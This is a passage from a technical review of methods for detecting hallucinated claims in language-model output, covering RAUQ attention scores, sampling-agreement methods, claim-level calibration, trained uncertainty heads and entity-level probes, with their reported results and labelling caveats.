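A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the available tokens. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few heads usually give the immediately preceding token a high weight, but that this weight tends to fall when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B wrongly mentioned a falcon when asked what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII, and the weight in one such head dropped sharply at that word.

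Their method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), looks at the middle third of the model's layers. In each layer it selects the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a confidence for each token in turn:

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the selected head's attention weight on the preceding token, and cᵢ₋₁ is the preceding token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. The constant α sets how much the token's own probability counts relative to the attention weight and previous confidence. If α is 0.2, the token probability is 0.8 and the previous confidence is 0.5, an attention weight of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.40, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.20. A low previous confidence also lowers the result, so the method can partly account for earlier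 mistakes.

For each layer, RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these values over the whole answer, and it uses the highest average as its uncertainty score. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on twelve datasets of question answering, summarization and translation. They scored each method by how much rejecting the most uncertain outputs improves the average quality of the rest, so higher is better. With Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ scored 0.413 on average, against 0.370 for perplexity and 0.299 for CCP. RAUQ had the highest average on all four main models, though on Qwen-2.5 7B it beat perplexity by only 0.004. CCP did worse than perplexity on all four, so its advantage on biographical claims does not generally carry over to whole outputs.

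The study also found that trained scores can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. On ten of the datasets, the best trained method averaged 0.538 when its training data resembled the test data, compared with 0.432 for RAUQ. On unfamiliar data, the best trained method averaged only 0.279.

All these results are for whole outputs. RAUQ computes a confidence for every token, so it could score a single unit by averaging the negative logarithms over only that unit's tokens. It would still need the whole answer to select the heads, because a matrix entry of one or two tokens is too short to show which heads usually attend to the preceding token. The token before an entry is also often a comma or line break, and attention to a separator may not fall when the entry is wrong.

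A wrong unit could also lower the score of a correct one after it, though this effect should be short-lived. With α at 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.5, a token's influence shrinks to 40% at each step and to about 1% after five tokens. The recursion therefore could not track the kind of long-range decline that Amit and colleagues found in SALT, but it could blur the difference between neighbouring units. A test on labelled units would have to compare RAUQ with each unit's own perplexity, which the formula gives when α is 1. This comparison matters especially for instruction-tuned models, for which Vazhentsev and colleagues replace the token probability with an entropy-based signal and set α to 0.9, which gives attention only a small role.

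### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has learned a fact, that fact will probably appear again when the model answers the same prompt a second time. Sampling methods therefore generate several answers and check how many support each claim in the original answer. They need only the text of the answers, so they also work with models whose probabilities and attention weights are hidden.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote one original answer and ten more samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the original answers into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

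The simplest method, claim-response entailment, averages the probability that each sampled answer implies the claim. Graph-based methods collect the claims from all the samples, link each claim to the answers that imply it, and measure how central each claim is in the resulting network. Question-based methods turn a unit into a question, have the model answer it repeatedly, and compare the answers. The table gives each method's range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of the method for each model.

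| Method | Unit | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based | claim | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Question-based | claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence-response entailment | sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Matching each sentence to the closest one in each sample | sentence | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Question-based | sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

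Claim-response entailment was within 0.01 of the best method in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph-based methods therefore offer almost no improvement, despite extra steps such as splitting every sample into claims and merging the lists. Question-based methods do badly on claims because small claims are often hard to turn into good questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter. The model can give a different correct answer each time, which looks like uncertainty.

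Scores for claims also ranked better than scores for sentences, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims from the claim test but kept all sentences in the sentence test. The sentence labels were also less reliable. When GPT-4o checked a sample of the labels, its agreement with Gemini, corrected for chance, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. Noisy labels lower the AUROC of even a good score. Still, claim scores are more useful in practice because they locate errors more precisely.

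A claim's score depends on how the method treats samples that don't mention it. Suppose a model invents an award in its answer, one of ten samples repeats it, and the other nine don't mention it. The share of samples that support the claim is 0.1. If the method ignores the nine samples, as CCP ignores neutral words, the score is 1, or complete confidence. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment beat a version that leaves out the neutral category for every model and dataset. A claim's absence from other samples is evidence against it because an invented detail is unlikely to recur, but counting absence also lowers the scores of true details that a model seldom mentions, such as the sale of Ronald Wayne's stake in Apple.

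Bouchard and colleagues also used the scores to edit answers. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it also removed many correct claims. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were correct before filtering. About 45 of the 50 remaining claims were correct, so the filter removed about 27 correct claims along with 23 wrong ones.

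Their test of whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on the other is less informative. For Llama 4, transferring the cut-off lowered claim-response entailment's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.03. But most claims are correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81 on biographies and 0.85 on the other dataset. The transferred cut-offs did no better, scoring 0.81 and 0.83.

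*IUQ* (2026) scores each claim by the share of samples that support it and adjusts that score for unfaithful claims earlier in the same response, using exponentially decaying weights. The SALT experiments suggest a similar extra signal.

### Good calibration per response can hide poor calibration per claim

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared how well calibrated confidence scores were for claims and for whole responses, using seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models answered questions from three datasets covering biographies, 38 selected topics, and subjects that users had raised with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search results.

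The main sampling method scored each claim by the share of 20 additional answers that supported it. The study compared the ECE for claims with the ECE for whole responses. A response's confidence was the average score of its claims, and its accuracy was the share of its claims that were correct. The table gives the results for three of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Biographies: response | Biographies: claim | Selected topics: response | Selected topics: claim |
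|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Calibration was generally worse for claims than for responses across datasets and scoring methods, at least partly because averaging can cancel out errors. If half the claims in a response are scored 0.9 but are right 70% of the time, and the other half are scored 0.3 but are right 50% of the time, both halves are off by 0.2. The average score and the average accuracy are both 0.6, so the response looks perfectly calibrated, and an operator who tests only whole responses would miss the errors. In SALT, however, calibration was slightly better for atomic units than for lines.

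The share of supporting samples ranked claims fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.84 across all seven models and three datasets. Combining it with the model's stated confidence improved the results. Ignoring silent samples made the results worse, as it did in the study by Bouchard and colleagues, and reduced the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.66 for the three models above.

Average support was also lowest for claims in the middle of an answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* suggests that models tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which recur in most samples. The middle contains more specific facts, and different samples include different ones. A claim can therefore score high because it is generic, or low because it is a detail that the other samples left out.

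### What each signal costs

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | probabilities of about ten alternatives per word | a small entailment model | 3–8% more running time, excluding claim extraction |
| RAUQ | token probabilities and attention weights | simple arithmetic | 0.3% more running time |
| Claim-response entailment | text only | ten more answers, claim extraction and about 250 entailment checks per prompt | 2.5 hours of checks per model and dataset, excluding generation |
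| Graph-based sampling | text only | about 31 more model outputs and 750 entailment checks per prompt | 7.5 hours of checks per model and dataset, excluding generation |

Generating the samples usually takes the most computation. In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, sampling methods for whole outputs added between 425% and 820% to the running time. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one sample to three raised the AUROC for claims by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Five samples are therefore a sensible default and need roughly half the computation of the ten in the table.

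A trained function that runs alongside the original answer would be valuable even if it were only as accurate as sampling, because it would avoid generating extra answers. It would be hard to justify if it did no better than CCP, which needs almost as little compute and no labels. The AUROCs reported for CCP are lower than those for sampling, but they come from different models and claims, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the extra samples add.

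### False beliefs that recur in every sample

A model that has learned a false birth year may repeat it in every answer. *TrAC* (2026), a paper on scoring answers to reasoning problems, notes that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a correct answer and to an error that occurs in every sample. These ties limit how well sampling can rank claims. Suppose every sample supports the same 70% of the correct claims and the same 30% of the wrong ones. Even if the score ordered the remaining claims perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.81. Drawing more samples would not help if the errors kept recurring.

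*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and finds that all four main types of detection method perform poorly on them. As models grow, these errors remain as common or become more common, while errors that vary between samples become much rarer. The results for different model sizes in *Atomic Calibration* fit this pattern. In all three model families, the AUROC of the sampling score was lower for the largest model than for the smallest on every dataset. In the Qwen2 family, it fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on the selected topics. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the drops were less than 0.01 and the study did not count self-consistent errors.

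CCP and RAUQ can both miss mistakes that a model makes confidently. If a model gives a false year a probability of 0.98, the alternative words cannot reveal the mistake. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined RAUQ's scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Of the 20 answers with the highest uncertainty, 19 were wrong. Half of the 20 with the lowest uncertainty were also wrong, mostly because they repeated such misconceptions.

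Repeated samples can agree on a mistake even when the model has documents to consult, because every sample may rely on the same mistaken document. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that errors can come from the retrieved text as well as from the model's own knowledge.

A second model may be more useful, because self-consistent errors often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that a probe using another model's hidden states detected these errors significantly better in three model families. The probe has to be trained on labelled examples, but that may be worth the effort here.

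## A trained network that reads attention maps: uncertainty heads

The simplest trained confidence functions still take token probabilities as input, but learn how to combine them instead of using a fixed formula. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) built one called LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), which also takes the words as input. They had noticed that Llama 2 7B gave dates higher probabilities than people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both. An average treats a probability of 0.8 the same for a date as for a name, but a function that also uses the words can learn to assign lower confidence to the date.

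LARS uses RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Its input is the question followed by the answer, with a code after each answer token that shows which interval the token's probability falls in. Yaldiz and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals that each hold about the same number of training probabilities. The code is a vector with one block of positions per interval, with ones in the block for the token's interval and zeros elsewhere. With four intervals and eight positions, a probability in the third interval has the code 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0. The network outputs one number, which training raises for answers labelled correct and lowers for the others.

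| Score for Llama 2 7B's answers to trivia questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.697 |
| Best fixed formula that weights tokens by meaning | 0.751 |
| Trained on probabilities only | 0.721 |
| Trained on text only | 0.750 |
| LARS, trained on both | 0.851 |

A rule fitted to the probabilities alone scores only 0.02 higher than the plain average, though Yaldiz and colleagues used a simpler network for that test. Using the text alone works about as well as the best formula, presumably because errors are more common with some kinds of question and answer. The large gain comes from combining the probabilities with the text.

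LARS also loses much of its advantage when the task differs from the one it was trained on. On Llama 2 7B's answers to arithmetic word problems, its AUROC was 0.603 after training on trivia and similar questions, compared with 0.720 after training on such word problems. On Llama 3 8B's answers, the trivia-trained version reached 0.684, below the 0.719 of the best fixed formula.

LARS scores whole answers. A function that scores one claim in a biography also has to know which tokens make up the claim.

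### What the uncertainty head computes

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a small network, called an uncertainty head, that runs alongside a language model and scores each claim in the model's answer. The uncertainty head is separate from the model's attention heads but takes their attention weights as input. It scores a claim in five steps.

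1. For every token in the answer, collect the weights that each attention head in each layer gave to the few tokens just before it. Mistral 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a window of two tokens gives 2,048 weights. Add the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at that step.
2. Compress these numbers into a shorter vector with a small network.
3. Add one of two learned vectors, depending on whether the token belongs to the claim.
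4. Update each token's vector with a small transformer (two layers for Mistral 7B), which draws on the vectors of the answer's other tokens.
5. Average the updated vectors over the claim's tokens and pass the result to a classifier. Its output, u, is between 0 and 1 and should be higher for wrong claims.

The third step lets the head separately score claims that share words. "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" contains one claim about the year and another about the subject, and different tokens are marked for each. The fourth step lets the rest of the answer affect a claim's score, so the head could learn the pattern Amit and colleagues found in SALT, that errors tend to follow errors. Shelmanov and colleagues did not test whether it learns this.

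Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

−y log u − (1 − y) log(1 − u)

where y is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. For a wrong claim, the loss is 0.22 if u is 0.8 and 1.61 if u is 0.2, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It changes only the head's roughly 10 million parameters. The language model stays frozen and writes exactly the same answers as before.

The best attention window was short, usually two to five tokens. In most attention heads, the weight on the preceding token had almost no correlation with errors, but in a few the correlation was moderate, either positive or negative. This partly supports RAUQ, the untrained method that looks for drops in that weight. A trained network can also use heads where it rises when the model makes a mistake.

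When Shelmanov and colleagues used attention from one layer at a time, layers 14, 18 and 20, in the middle of the model, worked best. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes a much simpler classifier, trained on how unevenly each attention head spreads its weights. The signal was again mainly in the middle layers, and it was found mainly on factual tokens such as names and numbers.

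### Labels from GPT-4o

To train the head, Shelmanov and colleagues needed thousands of claims labelled right or wrong. They had each language model write 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people, expecting the biographies to be mostly right but contain some errors. They used these natural errors because planted ones might differ from the mistakes a model makes.

GPT-4o then split the biographies into claims and labeled each one supported, unsupported or unknown. "Unknown" is for general statements whose truth is not worth judging. GPT-4o first wrote out its reasoning and then reduced its verdict to one word, which worked substantially better than a single step. GPT-4o does not appear to have consulted any source, whereas FactScore uses Wikipedia.

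Labelling one model's biographies cost about $100. Mistral 7B's biographies contained 57,671 claims, so each label cost less than a fifth of a cent. Training one head, including the search for good settings, took about 150 GPU hours.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Shelmanov and colleagues compared the head with four untrained scores, of which claim-conditioned probability (CCP) did best, and with three earlier trained methods.

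- **SAPLMA** passes each token's hidden states through a small neural network and averages the results over the claim.
- **Lookback Lens** computes, for each attention head, C/(C + G), where C is the average attention to the prompt's tokens and G is the average attention to the tokens written so far. If C is 0.003 and G is 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A logistic regression turns the ratios into a score.
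- **Factoscope** uses hidden states together with the way the model's leading candidate words change from layer to layer. In this comparison it ran on the same kind of transformer as the uncertainty head.

All the trained methods learned only from biographies. The table gives the PR-AUC for detecting wrong claims in Mistral 7B's output. Each subject has 100 test prompts and more than 2,000 claims.

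| Subject | Guessing | CCP | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Factoscope | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
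| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The head was best on every subject except landmarks, where SAPLMA was ahead by 0.01. It beat CCP by at least 0.10 on every subject, which is enough to justify obtaining the labels if they are sound. The comparison includes no methods based on repeated sampling, so it does not show whether the head could replace them.

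The lower scores on unfamiliar subjects don't necessarily mean the head ranks claims worse there, because wrong claims are also rarer. On movies, for example, the head scores almost five times as high as guessing, compared with 2.3 times on biographies. AUROC for each subject would make the comparison easier, but the study reports only PR-AUC.

When Shelmanov and colleagues added training data on every subject except the one under test, PR-AUC rose by at most 0.02. They suggest that larger and more varied training sets could improve the head further, but this small gain only weakly supports that.

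Another test changed the language but kept biographies as the subject. A head trained on English biographies generated by Gemma 2 9B scored as follows.

| Language | Guessing | Best untrained score | Best earlier trained method | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

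Lookback Lens was the best earlier method in every language, tied with SAPLMA in German. In Chinese, SAPLMA and Factoscope scored only 0.33 and 0.35, below plain average entropy at 0.44. Both rely on hidden states, and their training on English seems to have carried over less well than that of the attention-based methods.

### Attention compared with hidden states

The methods differ in both their inputs and their networks, so the main results don't show why the head did better. Shelmanov and colleagues therefore trained the same type of transformer on different inputs, tuned each version separately, and compared the versions on the biographies set aside for tuning.

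| Inputs | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.582 |
| Factoscope's inputs | 0.588 |
| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Lookback Lens ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states to the head's usual inputs made it perform worse. Versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while versions with attention sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the text's subject, so a network can use them to memorize which topics had errors in the training data instead of learning a general sign of error.

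Most of the head's advantage over Lookback Lens seems to come from its transformer rather than the raw attention weights. Lookback Lens trailed the head by 0.10 on the test biographies with its own logistic regression, but by only 0.03 when its ratios were fed into a transformer, though the two comparisons use different claims. No version was trained only on token probabilities, so we can't tell how much attention adds to them.

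*ChainUQ*, a later paper from another group, found a smaller advantage for the uncertainty head. It tested versions of the same methods on whole answers from Llama 3.1 8B, giving each about 2 million trainable parameters. On the type of question used for training, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.749 and the uncertainty head 0.745. The head scored about 0.01 higher than SAPLMA on two other datasets and about 0.02 lower on a third. All the methods used the same stored internal states, so the head may have lost the benefit of the inputs chosen for it. The marks that separate one claim from another are also less useful for scoring a whole answer.

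Attention is also useful in speech recognition. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) trained logistic regressions on attention features, and these beat the uncertainty baselines for two speech models on recordings like those used in training.

### Running cost and access

The head added 4.9% to the time Mistral 7B took to write its answers, compared with 8.6% for CCP. Both figures exclude the time needed to split the answers into claims. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small specialized model could do the splitting with negligible overhead, although they used GPT-4o in their experiments. They also released heads that score single tokens and so don't need the answers split into claims.

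Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Shelmanov and colleagues report that the head takes up 40 MB, but *ChainUQ* measured 51.7 GB of GPU memory for its version and 21.7 GB for SAPLMA. Both *ChainUQ* figures probably include stored inputs for many answers at once, and attention maps are large. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for scoring claims in several languages, excludes one attention-based method because attention weights are typically unavailable in production.

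Each language model also needs its own uncertainty head, since models differ in their layers and attention heads. LARS is easier to reuse because it needs only text and token probabilities. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B's answers and applied it to Llama 3 8B's, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.874 after training on Llama 3 8B's own answers. Shelmanov and colleagues have released trained uncertainty heads for several Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 models, so users of those models don't have to train their own.

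### When one model makes every label

GPT-4o labelled both the training biographies and the test claims on all eight English subjects. If GPT-4o makes the same kinds of mistake on every subject, the head can learn to reproduce them, which would raise its score in every test.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 claims are wrong. GPT-4o marks 120 of these as wrong, along with 60 correct claims about obscure details. A head that ranked those 180 claims as the most doubtful would have a perfect PR-AUC on GPT-4o's labels, even though a third of the claims it flagged would be correct and it would miss a fifth of the errors. Mistakes that the head shares with GPT-4o can therefore raise its measured score, whereas random labelling mistakes usually lower it.

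The results on unfamiliar subjects are good evidence that the head learned something more general than facts about people. They are weaker evidence that it detects false claims, because it may instead detect claims that GPT-4o tends to label as false. This problem could affect the lead over CCP most, because CCP is not fitted to GPT-4o's labels and cannot learn its labelling patterns. The comparison with SAPLMA, Lookback Lens and Factoscope is fairer because they learned from the same labels, but a more powerful network may also be better at learning those patterns.

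The head's inputs limit the problem somewhat. They don't include the words themselves, so the head can't directly learn that GPT-4o tends to reject a certain phrase or name. But attention patterns and probabilities may still reveal that a token is part of a number or a rare name.

Human labels for a sample of the test claims would be the clearest check. A second model could also relabel them. In *ChainUQ*'s own tests, the judge agreed with two larger models on at least 94% of final answers. Those were short answers to questions that usually came with supporting text, so agreement may be lower for claims in a biography written from memory. Two models can also agree because they make the same factual error.

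The subjects are also similar despite their number, since every prompt asked for an encyclopedia-style description of something famous. Larger changes of task hurt both LARS and the trained scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested. Success with cities and books is therefore little evidence of how the head would perform on matrices or form fields.

### Persian medicine and reasoning steps

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, trained new uncertainty heads for two 8-billion-parameter Persian medical models. Gaokerena-V specializes in medical knowledge and Gaokerena-R in reasoning. They first tried translating the English training data, but translation changed meanings and made it hard to match claims to tokens. Instead, they had both models answer 1,600 medical questions in Persian and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge the resulting claims.

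| | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 1,951 | 1,687 |
| PR-AUC from guessing | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| PR-AUC of the head | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| AUROC of the head | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Share of wrong claims flagged | 58% | 81% |
| Share of flagged claims that were wrong | 45% | 30% |

For Gaokerena-V, a reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would read about 530 of the 1,951 and find 58% of the errors. The heads rank claims almost equally well, and the difference in the last two rows mostly reflects their different thresholds for flagging claims. Each test set comes from only 50 answers, so small differences mean little.

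The study shows that the method works in another language, on a specialist subject and with a different labeller. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled both the training and the test claims, so the results could still reflect labelling mistakes shared by the two sets. Ghassabi and colleagues also compare the heads only with guessing, so CCP or perplexity might have done nearly as well.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, provides better evidence about the labels. It applies the same idea to single steps in a model's reasoning. The usual tool for this is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge each step from its text. Its uncertainty heads have fewer than 10 million parameters but matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times larger.

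The researchers trained heads for Qwen3 8B on 32,000 solutions to math problems. One head learned from DeepSeek-R1's labels, which cost more than $2,000 to produce, and another from labels that Qwen3 8B made for its own steps. The table gives their average PR-AUC for finding wrong steps.

| | Mathematics | Planning and general questions (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.37 |
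| Best untrained score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Best process reward model | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Head with DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Head with Qwen3 8B's own labels | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The head trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels did no better than the other, even though DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the evaluation data. This suggests that the heads don't succeed mainly by learning a labeller's labelling patterns, though the two labellers may still make some of the same mistakes. The untrained scores include methods that compare several samples, so a trained head can do much better than sampling, at least for reasoning steps.

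On one set of mathematics problems, combining an uncertainty head with a process reward model raised PR-AUC to 0.61, from 0.53 for the head alone and 0.59 for the reward model alone. The reward model scores the text of a step, while the head uses signals from inside the model that wrote it, so each can detect errors that the other misses.

These heads transferred from mathematics to planning better than the LARS results would suggest. This may be partly because the prompt made Qwen3 8B write every step as a self-contained operation on its own line, whatever the task. The steps therefore had clear boundaries and a similar form across tasks, whereas a biography and a matrix differ in form.

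## Probes that flag invented names, dates and citations

The names, dates, places, quantities and citations in a biography can be scored individually because each is a definite run of tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call these items entities. They trained probes that use a model's hidden states to flag invented entities as the model writes.

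### Why entities rather than claims

A program can't extract a claim until the sentence ends. Extraction also tends to reword the claim, so the program has to match it back to the original tokens, a step that uncertainty heads depend on. An entity such as the year in "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is a string of tokens in the answer, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears. During training, each token gets the label of the entity that contains it.

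Obeso and colleagues argue that checking entities catches most factual errors, because a false claim typically contains an entity that is invented or out of place. An entity must also fit its sentence to count as correct, so the year 1911 would be wrong in "Marie Curie was born in 1911".

### Labels from a model with web search

The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual questions, and from LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. The new prompts cover narrow academic topics, biographies, requests for references and landmark American court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages errors.

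Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues count entities with either of the last two labels as invented. Claude sometimes flagged a phrase that wasn't in the answer, so their software discards any entity that doesn't match the text word for word. The median entity is five tokens long.

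To check the labels, a person searched for evidence on 50 random entities without seeing Claude's verdicts, and agreed with 84% of the verdicts. With so few entities, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Obeso and colleagues also rewrote Wikipedia passages as dialogue and planted 904 errors in 100 of these texts. Claude found 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The researchers note that real answers are probably harder to check than facts from Wikipedia.

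Claude correctly labeled every planted error that it selected as an entity, and missed the other 175 because it never selected them. These omissions affect the test as well as the training. The AUROC covers only entities that Claude selected, so an error it overlooks can't lower the probe's AUROC. However, a correct entity that Claude wrongly flags stays in the test with the wrong label.

When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. The choice between the two labelling models therefore doesn't affect the results much, but both are Claude models and may make many of the same mistakes.

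### The linear probe and its loss

The simplest probe computes one number for each token:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's hidden state, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe uses the hidden state from a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each hidden state in that model has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 10 million in an uncertainty head.

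A high pᵢ means the token probably belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, so one token with a high pᵢ is enough to flag the whole entity.

Training minimizes a mixture of two errors:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

BCE is the cross-entropy loss, which Shelmanov and colleagues also used for uncertainty heads. The left-hand sum runs over all tokens, and the right-hand sum runs over entities, using the maximum over each entity's tokens. The label y is 1 for invented entities and their tokens, and 0 for everything else. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for other tokens, because the other tokens are far more numerous. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

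Obeso and colleagues use the phrase "born in 2002" to explain the maximum. If the person was born in another year of the same decade, only the final "02" is wrong, but all four tokens have the label 1. Suppose the probe gives these scores:

| | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Loss for this token | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The probe has detected the error, but the four losses add up to 8.4. Training on them alone would raise its scores for "born", "in" and "20", which are just as common in correct dates. The loss on the maximum score is only 0.11. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a loss of 2.30 on the maximum, so the probe also learns to keep scores low for every token of a correct entity. The token-by-token loss is still useful early in training because it provides a signal for every token, while the loss on the maximum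 provides a signal for only one token per entity.

### Adapting the model without changing its answers

A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged, but Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA) in the layers before the probe. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

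The adapters change the hidden states so that invented and genuine entities are easier to separate. But the model also uses its hidden states to choose the next word, so the adapters can change what it writes. The total loss limits this by adding a penalty, weighted by λ, to the probe's loss, weighted by 1 − λ. The more effective penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the adapters, which is zero if they are identical. If the original model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the adapted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

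The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Version | KL divergence | Comparisons won | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, ordinary language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
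| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The KL penalty preserves the quality of the answers and barely lowers AUROC. However, the study's main LoRA results use the version with the weak language-modelling penalty, which noticeably harms the model's writing. The original model wrote all the test answers, so an operator using the same setup would have to generate text with the original model and then run the adapted model over it.

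### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy for an entity, they cut the text off just before it, had the model write ten continuations, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
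|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
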